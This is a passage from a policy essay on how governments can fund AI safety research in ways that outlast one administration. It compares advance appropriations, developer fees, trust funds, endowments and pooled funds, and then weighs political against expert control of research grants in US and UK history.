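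Civil society groups, safety advocates and labour organisations objected as soon as the draft came out. One group told Cybersecurity Dive that blocking state laws would be "a generational mistake". A safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Republicans, however, said regulation could hold back innovation, and Axios noted that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies.

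Three years is a long time to suspend state rules when companies release new models every few months. Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how strong the federal rules turn out to be. The $100 million should count for little, because Congress could authorize the same sum without affecting state law, as Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have done. H.R. 9363 leaves state law in place and passed its committee unanimously.

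The larger bill was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes under which the bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

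Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in late November that Obernolte still hopes to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers and have less need to trade away state laws, but their 56 Senate seats will leave them short of 60 votes, and Trump can veto what they pass. The bill for the centre alone should be the easiest to revive. It had bipartisan support in committee, and more than two dozen House members have since joined a cross-party caucus on AI safety, though lawmakers would still have to agree on how much money to provide.

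## Ways to pay for research beyond one government's term

A law that makes the US centre permanent would still leave its budget to a yearly vote. Governments that want to protect research for longer can approve funding further in advance, raise it outside the ordinary budget, give the money away permanently, or share the cost with other funders. A hostile government can undo any of these arrangements, but some take much more time and effort to undo than others.

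### What yearly renewal does to a five-year programme

Suppose a government starts a five-year research programme and decides each year whether to continue it. The first year's money is certain, and each of the four renewals carries a 15% risk of cancellation. The chance that the programme finishes is 0.85⁴, or 52%. The average number of funded years is the sum of the chances of reaching each year, 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 + 0.61 + 0.52 = 3.7. The government therefore pays for about three-quarters of the research on average, but gets a finished programme only about half the time.

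The 15% is an illustration, and real risk is higher after an election. If the whole risk instead fell on one renewal just after a change of president, with a 48% chance of cancellation, the programme would still finish 52% of the time. It would get 3.1 funded years on average if that renewal were the first of the four, and 4.5 if it were the last. A programme that begins early in a president's term can therefore expect more years of funding than one that begins just before an election.

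Having fewer renewals helps more. If the programme faces only one renewal, after the third year, with the same 15% risk of cancellation, it finishes 85% of the time and gets 4.7 funded years on average. These figures assume that officials cancel research only at renewal, but in 2025 the NSF cancelled grants regardless of how far along they were.

### Appropriations that last longer

Congress decides how long an agency has to commit the money it receives. One-year money expires on 30 September, multi-year money lasts until a later date, and no-year money never expires (Aherne 2024, *Appropriations Duration of Availability*). NIST's research account, which pays for the US centre, holds no-year money. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a copy of a funding schedule from the White House budget office, shows about $146 million in ordinary research money carried over from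 earlier years.

No-year money does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so a president cannot cancel it through a pocket rescission, which means holding funds until they expire. An office with money left over can also keep working through a government shutdown. But the budget office can still delay the money, and Congress can cancel whatever the agency has not committed. Aherne also points out that Congress often provides multi-year funds every year, so longer-lasting money does not mean fewer votes. The US centre's no-year money is therefore safer once Congress has approved it, but the next year's budget is as uncertain as before.

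Under House and Senate rules, a spending bill can provide money that stays available for several years or indefinitely only if an existing law authorizes it. A bill to establish the centre could authorize such funding for the long term, as the Great American AI Act would.

Advance appropriations go further, because Congress votes money that an agency can't use until the fiscal year after the one the bill covers, or later (Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding*). The best-known recipient was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a non-profit that passed federal money to television and radio stations. Congress funded it two years ahead from 1975. Senator Patty Murray's office says this was partly to insulate programming from politics (Office of Senator Murray's *Trump’s Rescission Package Would Devastate Local Public Radio, TV Stations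 Across America*).

Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in advance for fifty years, but that arrangement ended in 2025. In March of that year Congress approved $535 million for the corporation for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July, with about ten weeks left in the fiscal year, it cancelled that money and the 2026 funding, $1.1 billion in all, as reported in Roll Call's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting will shut down this fall* (2025). Private donations could not replace the federal money, and the corporation's board voted to dissolve it in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026).

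Senate rules made the cancellation easier because a bill to cancel funds at the president's request needs only a simple majority, not the usual 60 votes. A party without enough votes to pass its own budget can therefore still cancel funding that both parties agreed on.

Advance funding would help the US centre under a president who was indifferent to it. An evaluator with a job offer from an AI company would know that the centre could pay salaries for two more years, and the centre could hire without waiting for a late budget. But advance funding would offer little protection from a president whose party controlled Congress and wanted the centre closed.

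### Grants committed in full

An agency can also commit the money for a whole project when it makes the award, so the project doesn't depend on later instalments that a budget cut could stop.

Changing to this system temporarily reduces the number of new grants. For example, an agency with $100 million a year might support 100 five-year grants, each costing $1 million a year. Twenty grants end each year, so $80 million goes to continuing projects and $20 million pays for the first year of 20 new ones. If the agency commits all five years of funding at the start, the same $20 million covers only four new grants. The number rises to eight, 12 and 16 in the next three years and returns to 20 in the fifth. Over the first four years, the agency makes 40 new awards instead of 80, and young researchers who don't yet have a grant bear most of the loss.

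Agencies can also commit money to a grant without paying it all out at once, which is why the NSF could keep the unspent part of the grants it cancelled in 2025. To protect a project from termination as well as from budget cuts, an agency would have to pay in advance or give up its right to end a grant without alleging fault. Trump's August 2025 order on grants instead sought to make such terminations easier.

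### Britain's ten-year budgets

Labour promised ten-year research budgets in its 2024 manifesto, and its government published rules for them in May 2025. The National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) was the first British institution to receive a ten-year budget, according to UKRI's *Ten-year backing for NQCC gives certainty to quantum computing*. That budget is part of £670 million for quantum computing as a whole, according to NQCC's *UK government announces £670 m for quantum computing*.

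The UK government's *Awarding ten-year R&D funding* (2025) lets departments choose ten-year funding for organisations that need long-term money to maintain national facilities, attract talent, work with other countries or form partnerships with industry. After the current spending review ends, the recipient is supposed to get at least an agreed minimum and can ask for more. A review at least two years before the funding ends gives the recipient time to prepare if it won't be renewed. Departments should also limit how much of their budget they commit in this way, and the guidance gives the example of a 10% limit, which would allow £10 million from a £100 million budget.

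Ten-year funding is less secure than it sounds, because every agreement must let the government end it without alleging fault and recover money the organisation has not spent. Departments must also avoid suggesting to recipients that the full ten years are certain. *Ten-year R&D budgets* (Derby, 2025), written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, notes that the funding need not last ten years. The Campaign wanted a clear way to end projects that fail, which is sensible, but a minister who dislikes the research could use the same clause.

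A ten-year settlement would nevertheless keep UK AISI's funding going unless somebody chose to stop it. The institute currently has a budget to 2030, and after that it gets money only if a spending review provides it. It has a reasonable case for a ten-year settlement based on talent and international work. It also turned three in November 2026, the minimum age the guidance suggests as an example.

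### Charging AI developers

The usual model for industry funding is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 drug companies have paid it to review new medicines, and the fee for an application with clinical data now exceeds $4 million. Fees from all the industries the FDA oversees supply nearly half of its budget. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, and the current law expires in September 2027.

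The Great American AI Act would fund the US centre in a similar way, by charging auditors and large developers for its costs. Ten developers could cover the $28 million that Trump requested for 2027 by paying $2.8 million each, less than a company pays for one drug review. The bill goes further than the FDA model by letting the centre spend its fees without an appropriation, which the FDA needs.

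Critics say an agency funded by an industry will start to treat companies as customers. The FDA negotiates with drug companies before each renewal and accepts targets for how fast it reviews their products. The danger is greater in AI, where a few companies would pay most of the bill and each would have more influence. Congress could reduce this danger by setting a compulsory charge in law based on company size, so that a developer could not pay less by threatening to withdraw. It could also exclude the speed and outcome of the tests from any negotiation over money. The present arrangement also has this problem, because companies share their models with the centre voluntarily and could stop if they disliked its findings.

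Fees do not protect an agency's staff from dismissal. In 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, despite the agency's fee income. A president could likewise keep the AI fees and dismiss the evaluators they were meant to fund.

### Trust funds and bonds

A trust fund can separate those who pay for research from those who choose it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which Congress created in 2010, compares medical treatments to find which work best for patients. A trust fund supports it with a fixed annual sum from the Treasury and a charge on health plans, recently $3 to $4 a year per person covered. The head of the Government Accountability Office, who works for Congress, appoints most of the institute's board, so neither the president nor the health secretary can fill it with allies.

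The institute survived Trump's first term, and in December 2019 Congress extended its funding for ten years. But the funding had been due to expire that September, and the institute relied on stopgap laws for almost three months. Congress had also restricted the institute's work from the start by forbidding it to judge treatments against a fixed cost per year of healthy life. The trust fund makes the institute's budget predictable, but legislators still decide which questions it may study.

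An AI version could charge large developers and put the money into a fund for university research on alignment and interpretability, with a board chosen in the same way. A company would find it hard to influence a particular grant, because its payment would not go directly to the team studying its model. This design protects against capture better than direct fees do, but it requires a new tax, which is harder to pass than an appropriation.

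In January 1967 the Carnegie Commission, a private panel whose report led to the creation of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, proposed a tax on television sales so that public broadcasting's money would not depend on yearly votes. Congress created the corporation but rejected the tax. Had the tax existed, Congress would have had to repeal it to cancel the corporation's funding in 2025. A party can also do that with a simple majority, through budget reconciliation, so the tax might only have delayed the corporation's closure.

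A state can sell bonds to raise research money before a hostile government takes office. It spends the proceeds over several years and repays the lenders from later budgets, whether or not later politicians support the research. California funds its stem cell institute this way. Borrowing $100 million at 4% and repaying it in equal instalments over 20 years costs about $7.4 million a year, or $147 million in total. Once investors have bought the bonds, a new governor can save money by cancelling the research only if they also find another use for the proceeds. Bonds the state has not yet sold are easier to stop. The US government does not normally issue bonds for a single programme, so this method suits states better.

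### Endowments

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests, spending only part of the return. Britain gave Nesta, originally the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, £250 million from the National Lottery. An Act of Parliament created Nesta as a public body in 1998, under Labour. In 2010 a new coalition government, which was closing or reorganising many public bodies, decided to turn it into a charity. A charitable trust has held the money since 2012, so the change of government left Nesta more independent.

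A 4% payout is a common rule of thumb. If investments earn 4% a year above inflation, the fund can spend that much for ever without shrinking. Dividing the yearly budget by 0.04 gives the size of the endowment:

| Yearly budget | Endowment at 4% |
|---|---|
| $10 million (the US centre's appropriation) | $250 million |
| $100 million (the Great American AI Act's figure) | $2.5 billion |

The result depends heavily on the return. If the $250 million earned 3% above inflation and still paid out $10 million a year in today's money, it would run out after about 47 years.

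The main objection to an endowment is that it ties up capital. A government that sets aside $250 million to spend $10 million a year could instead use that money to fund the centre's present budget for 25 years. The objection is especially strong for AI safety, because research that starts in 2050 may come too late to affect the systems that worry people now.

A fund that spends down its principal avoids much of this cost. At the same 4% return, a fund of about $81 million could pay out $10 million a year for ten years and then close. It would cost about a third as much as the permanent endowment and last through at least two presidential elections. Its supporters would also have to show after ten years that the work deserved more money, which a permanent fund would not require.

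Giving money to a charity is the hardest of these steps for a later government to reverse, because the government no longer owns the money. Parliament or Congress could still pass a law to tax it or take some of it back. In 2025 Congress raised the top tax rate on the investment income of the richest university endowments from 1.4% to 8%. The public also loses some control over how the money is used. Nesta's trustees have moved its work towards early childhood, health and home energy, far from the broad support for science and the arts that its original name suggested. An AI safety endowment would need a precise purpose in its founding documents, or its trustees might lawfully turn to other work.

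### A foundation for NIST

Several American science agencies, including the NIH and the CDC, have charities that raise private money for their work. Members of both parties have proposed one for NIST. The Senate bill, the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would create a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement). The American Institute of Physics' page on the House version, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (AIP, 2025), lists no action after the bill's introduction on 1 April 2025.

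NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation, which would have to plan to support itself within five years. Even the higher figure is only an eighth of the US centre's appropriation, so donors would have to provide most of the money. The foundation could spend it on fellowships and stipends for guest researchers at NIST. Even a small sum might help the centre this way, because the centre could bring in evaluators without waiting for Congress to create posts.

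AI safety groups supported the idea in 2024, when an earlier version came before the House. The House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) lists the Center for AI Policy and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety among its backers, along with Microsoft and four former NIST directors. The Center for AI Policy argued that NIST was chronically short of money, that private gifts should supplement public funding, and that the board would have to prevent conflicts of interest.

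The Senate bill has some safeguards against donor influence. The foundation would name its donors every year, disclose any conditions on their gifts, and limit their say in who receives the money. Board members could not take part in decisions that affect their own finances. But the bill does not stop an AI developer from paying for research at the agency that tests its models.

The foundation's board would be fairly independent. The commerce secretary would appoint the first 11 voting members through NIST's director, ideally from a list by the National Academies, and the board would fill later vacancies. No Commerce Department employee could vote. A hostile secretary could still make the foundation almost useless, because NIST would be allowed but not required to accept its money, and the centre's director could turn away researchers with private stipends.

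The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes moving staff into a laboratory that an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would measure and evaluate AI models and compete with industry for staff. The government uses similar laboratories for defence and energy research. A secretary could not dismiss the staff directly because they would not be civil servants, but the department would still pay for the laboratory and could let its contract expire.

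### Sharing the cost

Public broadcasting offers some evidence that having several sources of income helps organisations survive the loss of government funding. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which depended on Congress, has closed, but most of the broadcasters it supported are still operating, though many have cut staff or programmes. Its grants made up only 10.6% of public television's revenue and 6% of public radio's in fiscal 2024. Some rural stations relied on the grants far more, and some stations have announced that they will close.

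Pooling money from several funders makes a total loss of funding very unlikely but a partial loss more common. Suppose three independent funders each pay a third of a programme, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all three leave that year is 0.3%, compared with 15% for a single funder, but the chance that at least one leaves is 39%. A pool therefore suits a collection of small grants, but it would be a poor way to pay for a supercomputer that is useless until it is fully funded.

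The largest example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute started in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million in about seven months. Of more than 800 applicants from 42 countries, 60 won grants averaging about £450,000. The funders include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

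Three of the fund's contributors, UK AISI, UKRI and ARIA, get their money from the British government, so one spending review could reduce all three contributions. UK AISI also runs the fund. If ministers told its staff to stop, the other funders would still have their money but would need someone else to assess applications. Four of the contributors sell AI systems, although expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals.

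The Alignment Project has many funders, but its funding rounds have not been regular. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the project's website, later said without explanation that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

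Each funder in a pool also has a reason to wait for the others, because published alignment research benefits even those who did not pay for it. The Alignment Project's early growth suggests that this problem is manageable when one institution goes first and does the administrative work. Funders can also each promise to pay only if the others bring the total to an agreed sum. That removes the advantage of waiting, but if one government pulls out before the fund reaches the target, nobody has to pay.

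Philanthropy alone could not replace large public programmes quickly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which is the largest charitable funder in the field and also funds Transformer, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. That was a little more than the US centre's yearly appropriation. A new donor could change this, but a government might respond to the gift by cutting its own spending.

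American states could also fund safety research, and their election results do not always follow national ones. New York's Empire AI, a computing centre that several universities share, began in 2024 with a plan for up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from universities and private donors. It supports many kinds of research, but safety researchers there could use powerful chips that no federal agency controls.

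A second source inside the same government offers less protection. Transformer reports that a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology, brings the US centre's funding this year to about $15 million. The loan helps a small office, but the same administration controls both the loan and the centre's appropriation.

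### Which decisions each method protects

The table shows what protection each method adds at the four points where politics can affect research funding. A dash means little or no protection.

| Method | Amount | Purpose | Choice of projects | Release of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-year appropriation | – | – | – | Delayed money does not expire |
| Advance appropriation | Cancelling it takes a new law | – | – | – |
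| Grant committed in full | Later budget cuts do not reach it | – | No yearly renewal, but officials can terminate it | – |
| UK ten-year budget | Agreed minimum, which ministers can end | – | – | – |
| Fees on developers | Continue until the law expires | – | – | Strong if the agency needs no appropriation |
| Trust fund with its own board | Continues until the law expires | Changing it takes a new law | Board independent of the president | Law requires the payments |
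| Bonds | Fixed once investors buy them | Depends on the law behind them | Depends on who runs the fund | Cash is available once the bonds sell |
| Endowment held by a charity | Government has already paid | Trustees decide | Trustees decide | Trustees decide |
| NIST foundation | Adds gifts, but not a stable sum | Own board, which must coordinate with NIST | Own board | Foundation controls its money, but NIST can refuse it |
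| International pool | One government can withdraw only its share | Funders must agree | Outside experts advise | Each funder controls its own share |

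## Should elected politicians control this money?

Each of these methods takes some control over public money away from people whom voters can remove. Taxpayers pay for the research and have some claim to decide what it is for, though a researcher who has lost a grant may think the tradeoff worthwhile. American politicians' arguments about this delayed the creation of the NSF by several years.

### Bush, Kilgore and Truman's veto

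During the Second World War, Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat, proposed a federal science agency that would direct research towards social and economic needs. He wanted the president to choose its director and the money to be spread across the country. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, feared that politics would decide what scientists studied. In his 1945 report, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, he proposed a foundation governed by citizens who understood research and would choose the director themselves. It would have stable funds for several years at a time, and universities would control the research they did with its money.

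Bush accepted some democratic control. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes his 1947 testimony to Congress that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", by which he meant responsible to Congress. He and Kilgore disagreed mainly about the president's power over the agency and who should set its aims.

In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. The president would appoint 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would elect a committee of nine, which would normally appoint the director. President Truman vetoed the bill, complaining that it showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes" (Truman Library, 1947). He argued that with two part-time boards between him and the director, he could not hold anyone responsible for how the agency spent its money. He also pointed out that most members would work for institutions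 that could receive the grants, so people would suspect even honest members of favouritism. He thought full-time officials should make the decisions, with advice from eminent scientists.

The law Truman signed in 1950 let the president appoint the director as well as the board. Truman said in his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950) that nobody had seriously disagreed about the objective, only about the means.

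By Truman's argument, the agency needs an official whom the president, and through him the voters, can hold to account. By July 2026 the NSF had had no director for 15 months, and the White House had fired its whole board. That month Kratsios told a House hearing that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding", according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026). George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said a reliable source had told the committee's Democrats otherwise. "Someone's making decisions," he told FedScoop. "Who's doing it?" If Congress cannot find out who is making the decisions, the agency fails Truman's test as badly as the 1947 bill did, even though the president has far more power over the agency than that bill would have given him.

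### What insulation is supposed to achieve

Governments have a reason to neglect benefits that arrive after they leave office. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. AI safety research is a kind of preparation, so politicians may pay for too little of it.

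The record since 2024 only partly supports the argument that politicians neglect research that pays off after they leave office. UK AISI's budget has grown under Labour, and Trump asked Congress to more than double the US centre's. But both bodies test models that companies are releasing now, so a minister can see results within a term. The argument is stronger for alignment theory, which may take ten years to produce anything governments can use. Even there, it doesn't help decide which slow research to protect, because a scientist with a hopeless ten-year project can make the same appeal to the long term.

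Independence also affects whether people believe an evaluator. Suppose one new AI model in five has a dangerous flaw. An honest evaluator reports "no serious flaw" for 95% of the safe models and, by mistake, for 10% of the dangerous ones. After reading such a report, a hospital can lower its estimate of the chance of a dangerous flaw from 20% to about 3%. Now suppose officials secretly change half of all reports of serious flaws to "no serious flaw." The evaluator's tests are as accurate as before, but the chance of a dangerous flaw after a "no serious flaw" report is now about 12%. The hospital can't tell which reports officials have changed, so it has to trust every "no serious flaw" report less.

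There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result at the US centre, but the removal of its director and the halt to its reports give readers reason to share a little of the hospital's caution. UK AISI is a partial counterexample because its openness has earned it some trust without the protection of a statute, though a hostile minister could quickly end that openness.

Specialist teams are hard to rebuild, but this is a weaker reason for independence. It supports closing teams gradually rather than making them impossible to close, because it also applies to teams that do poor work.

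### The comparison with central banks

People who favour insulation often point to central banks, which many governments have made independent to stop politicians from raising inflation before elections. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the underlying problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later put it in a simple model. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, and *b* the government's gain from each point of surprise inflation, which briefly raises employment. The government's cost is

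½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ).

The government keeps its cost lowest by choosing π = *b*, whatever inflation people expect. People work this out and expect *b*, so inflation doesn't surprise them and the government gains nothing. If *b* is 4, the country gets 4% inflation and a cost of 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation and be believed, its cost would be 0, so it does better by giving up the choice. It can do this by handing the decision to a bank that doesn't face elections.

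Research grants have a similar problem. Once a professor has hired students because a government promised four years of funding, a new government can save money by breaking that promise, but other professors then become more cautious about relying on grants. Governments face the same problem with test results. They gain trust by promising to publish whatever their evaluators find, but are then tempted to withhold embarrassing findings.

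The comparison does not extend to choosing what to study. Even the Bank of England does not choose its own target. The British government sets it at 2% inflation, and the governor must write a public letter explaining why if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Anyone can check the inflation figure each month, but AI safety research has no such figure. If five years pass without a disaster, the research may have worked or the danger may have been small. After a disaster, nobody could easily say how much worse it would have been without the research. Voters could therefore fail to notice that an independent agency was pursuing the wrong aims.

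However, some duties of a safety institute are easy to check. Parliament or Congress could require it to publish a report within 60 days of testing a model, or to pay every grant instalment on time. The argument from central banks supports giving the institute independence in carrying out duties like these and in keeping promises already made, but not in choosing its mission.

### The argument for political control

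The present administration's fullest statement on public consent is a July 2026 report to the president. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, argues that only bodies that answer to voters can weigh one line of research against another on the public's behalf. In his view, those bodies set the aims, and scientists independently "design and execute" the research within them. He adds that a properly accountable system protects scientists' freedom to do so.

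Many defenders of the older system could accept that division. Craig McLean, a former chief scientist of the US ocean and weather agency, told PBS that elected officials have always stated their preferences through appropriations, after which agency experts and peer reviewers choose the projects (Brangham and Merchant, *New proposal would give Trump officials more control over scientific research grants*). The disagreement is about what the administration does in practice. Its August 2025 order on grants has political appointees discuss individual applications with review panels or programme staff before any award goes out, which gives them a substantial role in work that Kratsios would leave to scientists.

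The administration replies that grantmaking was already political. The White House budget office told PBS that the previous administration had "already politicized" federal grants to promote a far-left agenda. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, suggested at the July hearing that the NSF's reviewers are biased because university faculty lean liberal. Kratsios writes that the share of new NSF grants focused on DEI rose from a fraction of a percent in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2024. The August 2025 order was more cautious about the same figure, attributing it to what "one study claimed", while the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Stops Wasteful Grantmaking* (2025), said a study had "revealed" it. Like Senator Cruz's list, the figure depends heavily on what counts as a DEI project.

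Even if the figure is right, it doesn't support the order. The budget office says an elected administration politicized the grants. This is a reason to give every administration less influence over individual awards, but the order gives the current one more.

Babin instead complains about the reviewers themselves. Their politics might well affect how they judge a study of discrimination in hiring software, but party loyalty seems less likely to affect their view of a new method for finding hidden behaviour in a neural network. Political appointees also have stronger party loyalties than most professors. In *Trump blames bureaucrats, NGOs for grant crackdown* (Bravender, 2025), former officials said that earlier administrations gave civil servants a large part in awarding grants partly so that appointees would not appear to play favourites.

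### Experts' own interests

Truman's worry about conflicts of interest has held up better than the rest of his message. Kratsios repeats it almost eighty years later, noting that scientists who receive grants often review other people's applications. He also cites research showing that after a leading biomedical scientist dies unexpectedly, newcomers publish more in that scientist's subject, and their papers are more likely than others to become highly cited. This suggests that established scientists had been keeping them out, perhaps without meaning to.

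AI safety is especially exposed to this problem because the field is small. Many of the people qualified to judge an alignment proposal have worked with the applicant or have a rival theory. Others work for AI companies, which would benefit if public money went to the kinds of safety research they already do. A company might honestly believe in that research and still be a poor judge of whether the government should fund it. The complaints about ARIA's American awards and the worry about letting companies pay for their own evaluators have the same source.

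Agencies could change peer review without giving the decision to politicians. Kratsios himself recommends "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and fast grants for urgent ideas. Both could help an outsider in alignment research without requiring a political appointee to read the proposal. Neal Lane, who directed the NSF under President Clinton, objects to the report's dismissive treatment of peer review, according to Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report*. But an agency could try golden tickets for a tenth of its grants, keep ordinary panels for the rest, and compare the results.

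An independent agency may also persist with a mistake. Kratsios describes a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease that misdirected research for years. It collected more than 800 citations, and the journal retracted it only after 15 years. Experts can be slow to correct themselves, but other scientists had shown by 2012 that the result did not hold up, and the company sponsoring the work had stopped developing a drug from it. Politicians had no part in finding the error. In AI safety, ARIA dropped a large part of its programme when its staff decided that AI companies had overtaken it. ARIA changed course while independent of ministers, though an agency with less confident managers might have carried on.

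### Polanyi, Kitcher and Sarewitz

The classic defence of scientists' independence is *The Republic of Science*, a 1962 essay by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. He compared scientists to people putting together a jigsaw puzzle. Each watches the others and adds the next piece that fits, and a supervisor who assigned tasks in advance would only slow them down. Interpretability research often works like this, with one team's method becoming another's starting point. But Polanyi's comparison assumes that everyone can see the whole puzzle, whereas AI companies keep much of their most important evidence private. His scientists also choose the problems that seem most promising, which may not be the ones that matter most for public safety.

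In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher called research "well-ordered" when it pursues the questions citizens would choose together if they understood the science and one another's needs. He did not want a simple vote, because voters may not know what is possible and a majority can ignore a small group with a serious problem. On this view, neither an alignment researcher nor a cabinet secretary should decide alone how to divide money between preventing a loss of control over AI and preventing unfair hiring software. But nobody can observe what well-informed citizens would choose, so anyone can claim to speak for them. A panel of ordinary people who question experts for several days would be a rough substitute and would cost little compared with a research budget.

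Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, thinks Polanyi's kind of freedom has damaged science. In his 2016 essay *Saving Science*, he argued that scientists who answer only to each other produce many papers and too little reliable knowledge, and that research goes better when someone with a practical problem needs it to work. His favourite example of such a user is the US military. His argument favours bodies such as DARPA and UK AISI, whose results have waiting users, over open-ended grants. It gives less support to long-term alignment research, because the people who will most need the results may be the operators of AI systems that do not exist yet. Sarewitz wants scientists to answer to the users of their research, which is different from having a political appointee approve each grant.

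### The Haldane principle

British governments have long claimed to follow the Haldane principle, a compromise in which ministers set broad research budgets and researchers choose the projects. It is named after Lord Haldane, who led a 1918 review of how the government was organised, although the historian David Edgerton has argued that later politicians invented the tradition and credited it to him.

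Parliament wrote the principle into the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. Section 103 defines it as the principle that decisions on individual proposals "are best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. The British Academy (2017) welcomed the amendment as ensuring that people with the appropriate expertise would make these decisions. But the section requires only that an evaluation come before the decision, not that experts make it, and ministers need only "have regard" to the principle.

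Ministers also keep considerable power over UKRI. They can attach conditions to its grant, assign money to a particular research council, and give it binding directions about spending. The Act does bar them from framing a condition or direction around particular programmes of research when it concerns Research England, the part of UKRI that gives English universities general research funding. No equivalent ban covers the councils, which pay for individual projects. A minister who wanted to stop a council from funding research on AI bias would have to consider the Haldane principle, but could probably argue that a whole subject is not an "individual proposal".

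The Haldane principle suits university research on alignment fairly well. Ministers can decide to spend £15 million on the subject without knowing which mathematical approach deserves it. The principle is less suited to an institute that tests AI models, because the institute can't wait months for peer review when a company is about to release a model, and its staff can't each study whatever interests them. For that work the government may reasonably choose the questions, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Evaluators still need the freedom to choose the method and report the results, but the principle concerns the choice of projects and does not protect publication.

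### A division of powers

A better rule for AI safety would extend Haldane's. Elected bodies would set the amount and purpose of the funding, in public and in advance. Specialists would choose projects within that purpose, and evaluators would publish their findings. The government would honour grants it had awarded unless the recipient broke the terms or the work became dangerous. In the United States, Congress would make the final decision on amount and purpose because it makes the law, and the president could set priorities wherever Congress had left a choice.

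Applied to the events of recent years, the rule would allow several decisions that researchers disliked.

| Decision | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's requests to cut the NSF by more than half | Yes | Congress votes on them |
| Labour's shelving of £1.3 billion for computing | Yes | Ministers may set the amount |
| UK AISI's move away from bias | Yes | Ministers announced the new purpose |
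| The US centre's focus on Chinese models | Yes | But it must publish the results, whatever they are |
| Biden's instructions on DEI | Partly | Published criteria for future competitions only |
| The NSF's cancellation of grants in 2025 | No | The agency had already awarded them |
| The NSF's cuts of more than 5% to its older directorates | No | Congress had agreed on a different division |
| Appointees' approval of individual grants | No | Specialists choose the projects |
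| The halt to the US centre's reports | No | Officials may remove only dangerous details |

The removal of Collin Burns is harder to judge. A president can fairly expect the director to support the centre's purpose, but evaluators cannot report freely if their director can be dismissed for an unwelcome result. Requiring the White House to publish its reason for dismissing a director would offer modest protection. In Burns's case, it would have had to defend the view that having worked for Anthropic disqualifies someone, and Congress could have judged whether that was a good reason.

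Officials could also get around the rule by describing a purpose so narrowly that only one project fits it. For example, they could call for a named professor's test of a named model instead of research on "deception in AI models". Courts and auditors could check how many teams were able to compete, but in a very small field even an honest competition might have only one or two eligible teams.

A new government could honour old grants and still gain control of the money within a few years. Suppose an agency awards four-year grants and a quarter of them end each year. A new president who respects them all still controls a quarter of the money in the first year, half in the second, three-quarters in the third and all of it in the fourth, or 62.5% of the total over one term. Grants made under a mistaken agenda would end within four years, and researchers could finish what they had started.

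### When the other party sets the agenda

Support for insulating research funding from politicians tends to depend on who is in power. In the 1940s Truman, a Democrat, defended the president's authority over science against a Republican-controlled Congress. Today a Republican White House makes a similar case, and Democrats are the main defenders of expert review. Zoe Lofgren called the 2026 grant rule a "fatal blow" to American leadership in science, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump Administration for Plan to Politicize Research Funding* (2026). Steptoe reports that Russell Vought has accused the Government Accountability Office of changing its view of withheld funds depending on which party holds the White House.

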